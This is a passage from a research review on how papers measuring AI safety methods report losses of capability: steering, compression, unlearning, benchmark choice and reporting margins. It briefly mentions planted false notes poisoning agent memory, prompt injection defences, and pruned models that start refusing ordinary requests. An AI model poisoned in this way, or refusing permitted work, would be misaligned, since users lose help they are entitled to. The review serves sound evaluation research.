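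*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) offers some support for the formula, which fit the results better than two simpler curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and artificial task. But the formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, and it fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. Mittal's forecasts are also unreliable. The paper pairs 61% accuracy per step with 42% success on eight-step tasks, but at that accuracy the formula gives about 2%.

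### Do agents become more reliable as a task goes on?

Researchers have also checked whether the formula fits results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon.

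In METR's own measurements, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizon was a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, so agents were less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. In February 2026, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

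Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't support this conclusion either. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, agents will complete some short tasks of both kinds, but nearly all the long tasks they complete will be easy ones. The curve then flattens as if agents became more reliable as they worked, even though the risk didn't fall within any task.

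Zhao compared repeated runs of the same tasks to tell the two explanations apart. For five leading models in one METR data release, the results were evidence against a falling risk, if several untestable assumptions hold. In a later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The question is still open, so nobody can reliably convert a small loss on short tasks into a loss on long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also treats p^n as only a baseline.

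### How the choice of strength changes the result

Even a large and relevant test describes only the setting at which researchers ran it. This matters a great deal for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations:

new activations = old activations + α × v

To find v, researchers typically take the model's average activations on text with a trait and subtract its average activations on text without it. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), people usually tune α, which sets the strength, by trial and error. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at other things.

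Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors used such directions to control traits, such as "evil" and sycophancy, that can appear when a model trains on bad data. It tested two methods. Inference-time steering subtracts the direction while the finished model answers. Preventative steering adds the direction during training, so that training pushes the model less towards the trait, and then removes it for normal use. Anthropic's summary reported that preventative steering caused "little-to-no degradation in model capabilities" as measured by MMLU.

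One reader of the charts disagreed. By that reader's estimate, at a strength of 1.0 the "evil" score fell by almost half, from about 90% to about 50%, while MMLU fell from about 58% to about 50%. Since guessing earns 25% on MMLU, the model would have lost about a quarter of its score above chance.

The reader attributed these figures to preventative steering, but they may come from the chart for inference-time steering. The paper charts MMLU for both methods and reports that inference-time steering does more damage at high strengths. The figures are also one person's estimates from a graph. The disagreement would be easier to settle if the summary had given the trait and MMLU scores at the same stated strength.

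Researchers also differ in how much loss they allow when they choose a strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) picks whichever of four strengths gives the most control over the model's response to harmful requests while keeping at least 80% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score. A strength that lowered the score from 50% to 40% would still qualify. The paper states this rule, but a reader who saw only that the chosen strength had passed a utility check would probably expect a smaller loss.

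*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested steering under an explicit limit on benchmark losses, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the plausible loss on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag within one, three or five points. Raj then tested the same strength on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and met the same limit.

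| Allowed loss | Settings that survived on new questions |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 76.8% |

Most settings that seemed to lower accuracy by less than a point failed the second check. Some may have failed without doing real damage, because each benchmark had only 1,172 to 1,500 new questions. If steering changed the result on 10% of 1,500 questions without lowering accuracy, a loss of up to about 1.6 points would still be plausible, and the setting would fail. The one-point results therefore partly reflect the size of the test. They also reflect selection bias, since picking the strongest setting that passes favours settings that scored well by chance on the first set of questions.

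Raj found that settings within the limit could still damage abilities outside the three protected benchmarks. The additional tests included GSM8K and a test of how well the model predicts ordinary text.

An exam such as MMLU can detect damage well when an intervention acts on all text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a steering method that lowered the MMLU score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 16 points at the strength chosen for honesty. The model largely kept its abilities at the strength chosen for compassion. The honesty version treated ordinary neutral text as insufficiently honest and kept correcting it, so it interfered with every exam question. MMLU showed more damage than MT-Bench or AlpacaEval did.

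### The same problem in compressed models

People who compress models also claim to preserve quality, and researchers have examined those claims more closely than the ones in safety papers. The usual method, quantization, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Another method, pruning, removes parts of the network. A benchmark can miss the damage compression does, even though neither method is meant to suppress a particular ability.

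*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compressed models mostly stayed within two points of the original's accuracy, though at least 5% of their answers could flip from right to wrong or wrong to right. Singh found the same pattern across a larger set of 1,707 published comparisons, where the typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in score. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

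Kübler and colleagues object that flips are not evidence of damage. When they reran the same uncompressed model, 1.3% of its answers flipped because of tiny rounding errors, and changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Two 8-bit versions of one model had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second was measurably less accurate. A high flip rate does show that two models are not interchangeable, which matters to someone who relies on particular answers.

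Wu and Semenova (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found a similar cancellation in tests of social bias. Some compressed models had stable overall scores because their stereotyped preferences had risen for some groups and fallen for others. The models also often remained confident when they gave wrong answers about facts lost in compression.

The evidence on agents is less consistent. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) tested compressed models on planning, tool use, long texts and realistic applications. According to the summary in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use but 10% to 15% on the realistic applications. A short test of tool use would have missed most of the loss on realistic applications.

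*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), by contrast, reports that agent skills failed sharply when models were compressed below 3 bits, with no steady decline before that. The researchers tested three models on tool use in Polish, at settings from 8 bits down to 2. They had expected compression to damage agent skills before general quality, but they did not measure general quality on the same models, so they could not check which would fail first.

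*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang and Lange, 2026) also found a sharp threshold. Zhang and Lange pruned four models, retrained them and asked them to operate household devices. Ordinary models lost accuracy steeply after only a little pruning, while models that use only some of their parameters for each word tolerated much more. The models got specifics wrong, such as which device to adjust and to what value, before they lost the general intention of the request. Heavy pruning also made some of the ordinary models systematically refuse requests, although Zhang and Lange had not set out to make them more cautious.

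## The case for short tests, and the alternatives proposed

Researchers who develop a safety method may train dozens of versions of a model, so they need a test short enough to run on all of them. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) takes a sensible two-stage approach. It first tests every version on trivia questions, GSM8K and tinyMMLU (a 100-question substitute for MMLU), then runs the full MMLU on only the three best settings. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses 100-question samples of six benchmarks to compare many fine-tuned models under one fixed procedure.

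A hundred questions are enough to reveal a large loss. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Gemma model got better at planning with tools, but its score on 100 general multiple-choice questions fell from 84% to 67%, a loss that the planning test could not show. After fine-tuning, the model missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and got 4 right that it had previously missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

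Familiar tests also let readers compare a new method with older ones, but only roughly. On GSM8K, the undefended Llama-2-7B scored 15.2% in the Booster paper and 10.9% in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. That gap is bigger than many of the effects under study, so a fair comparison requires rerunning the older methods.

Many safety papers use small open models, which may fail agent tasks even before the intervention, as the original agents in the FATE experiments mostly did. Such models can score high enough on multiple-choice questions for a drop to be visible. This reason for using short tests is weaker than it was a few years ago, since Qwen3-4B completed 64% of its BFCL conversations before safety training. Running the original model first would show whether an agent test is too hard for it.

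### Whether one benchmark can stand for many

One benchmark might be enough if scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and across different models they largely do. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a public leaderboard. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. Four of the benchmarks test professional or agentic work, such as command-line tasks. For these, the average of a model's other eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation in its scores. That figure is somewhat inflated because the eleven included the other three professional and agentic tests.

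Other studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one factor explained 90% on five benchmarks, but it covers only 19 models.

These results support using one benchmark to rank unrelated models roughly. They say much less about a safety intervention, as a simple model of the scores shows:

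score of model m on test t = b(t) × g(m) + e(m, t)

Here g is the model's general ability, b is how strongly the test depends on it, and e is everything specific to that model on that test. Models differ greatly in g because some are newer and larger than others. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews an earlier study in which the leading ability correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. An intervention doesn't change the model's age or size, but it can lower e on one test by 30 points while g stays the same. One such model among a hundred would barely change the correlation between tests.

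Psychologists know well that a correlation across people may not hold within one person. According to *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, people who respond faster are often more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) adds that factor methods assume that tests relate to the underlying abilities in the same way in every model. An intervention that suppresses written answers but leaves letter choices intact breaks that assumption.

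Experiments on single models confirm that scores on different tests can diverge. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on new facts, in two subject areas each. This was ordinary fine-tuning, with no safety purpose. The table gives the average change in scores over the six resulting models.

| Test | Kind of answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Written | −44.9 |
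| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | Written | −36.0 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | Written | −30.5 |
| MATH-500 | Written | −28.0 |
| MMLU | Letter | −0.4 |

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models learned to give short answers. One prompt asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote 155 words. The fine-tuned model wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which isn't a letter or all in lower case. Safety data full of short refusals could plausibly have the same effect, and the reasoning models trained on one-sentence refusals also lost much of their ability.

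Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found that fine-tuning most harmed the abilities that post-training had improved most. After they fine-tuned a Qwen model on invented news articles, its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 49.9% to 24.5% and its IFEval score fell by 15 points, while its GPQA and BBH scores fell by less than two points. Across seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83 or more in three models and 0.56 in the fourth.

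Both of those quantities include the post-trained model's score, so a lucky or unlucky score would inflate the correlation. There are also exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B, which lost almost eight points on MMLU-Pro even though its base version had scored higher there than the post-trained one. Still, the finding suggests a simple way to choose tests, by favouring those on which the post-trained model clearly beats its base version.

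To justify using a single benchmark, researchers would need to show that changes in its score correlate with changes in other scores when they apply many interventions to the same model. Hossain and colleagues came closest to measuring this, finding that most other scores fell along with MMLU-Pro after 28 attacks. But they selected cases in which MMLU-Pro had already fallen, so their result doesn't show how often other abilities decline when MMLU-Pro doesn't. Nobody appears to have published a study of this correlation for safety interventions.

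### Why papers keep choosing the same tests

There is no published count of which utility tests safety papers use, and no audit of how often those papers leave out unfavourable results, so any suspicion that researchers choose tests their method will pass remains unconfirmed.

The nearest count is in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), which examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024. It found that 82% tested the model on a forget set and a retain set, and almost half used one of five benchmarks. It didn't count how many used general tests such as MMLU. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that earlier work "commonly relies on" MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC, but gives no numbers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) also list the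 usual tests without counting how many papers use them.

Much of the repetition comes from convention. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) says it chose its utility tests partly because they are widely used. The habit continues in late 2026. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses GSM8K, AlpacaEval, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) again uses film reviews and news topics to test protection against harmful fine-tuning.

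Software makes the familiar tests even easier to run. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran their seven general tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program that includes many standard benchmarks, but had to write their own scripts to test the new knowledge. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks and 382 papers that might use them. Researchers more often adopted benchmarks that had prominent authors and code that ran. The quality of the code made no clear difference. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes. These benchmarks tested safety and hallucination, so they are indirect evidence about utility tests. But a researcher with a deadline has the same reason to pick a utility test that works immediately.

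Researchers also face pressure from reviewers and readers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, found that the field expects results on dominant benchmarks even when a more specific test would suit the purpose better. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) points out that researchers rarely report uncertainty, though doing so would take negligible effort, and blames institutional barriers.

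Other fields offer better evidence of biased comparisons. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) found that, in papers on choosing input variables for statistical models, a paper's own method generally won more often when the paper included fewer datasets and rival methods. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites an audit of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain equations faster than older methods. Of those papers, 60 had understated how well the older methods performed. Understating the original model's score in a utility table would be the same mistake, and would make the loss look smaller.

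Neither pattern proves intent, because a small study can also favour a new method by luck. Several safety papers report evidence against their own methods. SecAlign's lead developer reported that it collapsed on agent tasks, and Sha and colleagues reported BFCL losses that contradict their abstract. But readers can't see tests that researchers ran and then left out of a paper. To tell whether researchers chose tests for favourable results or out of habit, readers would need a plan published before the experiments or a full list of the tests run.

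### How a test can exaggerate damage

Demanding tests have their own biases. Ko and colleagues' 98.7% failure rate, for instance, came from questions selected because the model failed them.

When a test has strict format rules, a small change in a model's output can cause a large drop in its score. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the share of BBH answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. That 39-point rise is larger than the 36-point fall in accuracy, so unreadable answers could account for most of the loss. Some of those answers may have been wrong anyway. Rescoring them with a judge that assesses meaning, as Hossain and colleagues did for TAR, would show how many.

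The strength of the training matters as much. When Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the learning rate that taught their Qwen model the most news, its IFEval score fell by 15 points and its mathematics score by 25. At another learning rate, the same method lowered those scores by four and five points, and the model still learned most of the news. Reporting only the first result would make ordinary fine-tuning look far more destructive than it has to be.

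This is a particular risk when researchers re-test a rival's method. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tuned the settings of each unlearning method separately. Several older methods then did much better than earlier papers had reported, and RMU overtook several newer methods on TOFU. A poor result at default settings may therefore reflect a lack of tuning.

Results from a single model can overstate or understate the damage. Fine-tuning on the news articles lowered Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score by 17 points, but fine-tuning on biomedical documents did not lower it. Shi and colleagues tested three models, all with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and leave open whether larger models would be harmed as much.

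### Reporting rules and what they cost

Yüce and colleagues state a rule for judging whether unlearning has degraded a model. They check each unlearned model with MMLU, a measure of repetitive writing, and a win rate against the original model. They use these scores only to detect loss and give no credit for increases, which may be noise or a side effect. Their main table marks a model as materially degraded if MMLU falls by more than two points, the repetition score falls by more than 5%, or the win rate is below 45%.

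| Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning invented authors | Forgetting score (higher is better) | MMLU | Repetition score (lower means more repetitive) | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 66.6% | 546 | 50.0% |
| RMU | 87.2 | 65.3% | 540 | 50.5% |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 65.3% | 236 | 11.0% |
| ATWU (their method) | 95.2 | 66.5% | 558 | 58.0% |

RMU and JensUn have the same MMLU score, and both pass that part of the rule. The other two checks show that JensUn's writing had broken down, even though it had the best forgetting score. Every column describes the same trained model, so a reader can also see what the model lost in forgetting.

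The rule is less reliable near its limits. All the win rates in the table are whole or half points, which suggests about 100 prompts and a standard error of up to five points. In a second experiment, ATWU passed with 46.0% while two other methods failed with 43.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yüce and colleagues also ran each final evaluation only once because of the cost of computing and the judge model.

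Other proposals would detect different losses, at very different prices:

| Rule | Main extra cost | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Test close to the changed behaviour | Writing and checking new questions for each intervention | Lost neighbouring knowledge, needless refusals |
| Require written answers | Hundreds of tokens per answer, and a reliable way to mark them | Gibberish, broken formats, ignored instructions |
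| Include multi-turn tasks | A simulated environment, many model calls and a capable original model | Missing tool calls, stopping early, errors that build up |
| Fix a margin in advance | Little for the margin itself, but often thousands of questions | Unacceptable losses reported as "not significant" |
| Report safety and utility at the same setting | Rerunning one of the two tests, at most | Pairs of scores that no single model achieves |

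Of the large improvements, adding written answers takes the least compute. The original models in Shi and colleagues' study averaged about 340 tokens per answer to general instructions, so 500 answers would take about 170,000 tokens, a small job for a small model. Reasoning models use more tokens. R1-Llama-8B averaged 7,600 per answer on GPQA questions, so 500 answers would take 3.8 million.

Tests close to the changed behaviour need the most judgment, because someone has to decide what the model should still do. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) notes that every utility test involves deciding what counts as useful and which losses are acceptable. A hospital and a software company would decide differently, so no fixed list of benchmarks can suit both.

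A stated margin also lets readers check whether researchers kept to it. When Padmanabhan and colleagues compared methods, they allowed each a drop of at most about five points on IFEval, mathematics and programming. Their own method lost 6.1 points on IFEval with Llama, and an older method lost 9.6 with Qwen3-8B, yet both appear in the table as preserving the model's capabilities.

For defences against prompt injection, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends reporting how many tasks the agent completes without attacks, how many it completes under attack, and how many attacks succeed. It criticises one benchmark, InjecAgent, for measuring only the attacks, since an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. In one of the paper's tests, PromptArmor and a simpler filter had the same utility, 57.5%, compared with 65.5% without a defence, but attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time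 against PromptArmor and 30.0% against the simpler filter.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) goes further for agents that keep notes between sessions, where an attacker may plant false entries. It proposes reporting the change in accuracy, the extra tokens used and the share of harmless notes that the defence wrongly blocks, each measured over repeated runs. False alarms can make an agent much less useful. The paper cites a detector that cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed by GPT-4o from 69.0% to 41.5%.

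Researchers could keep the two-stage procedure, screening many versions with short tests and running agent tasks and specialist questions only on the last few. The screening would need at least one written test, plus a few tool tasks for agents, because MMLU alone could not have shown which Meta-SecAlign variants still worked as agents.
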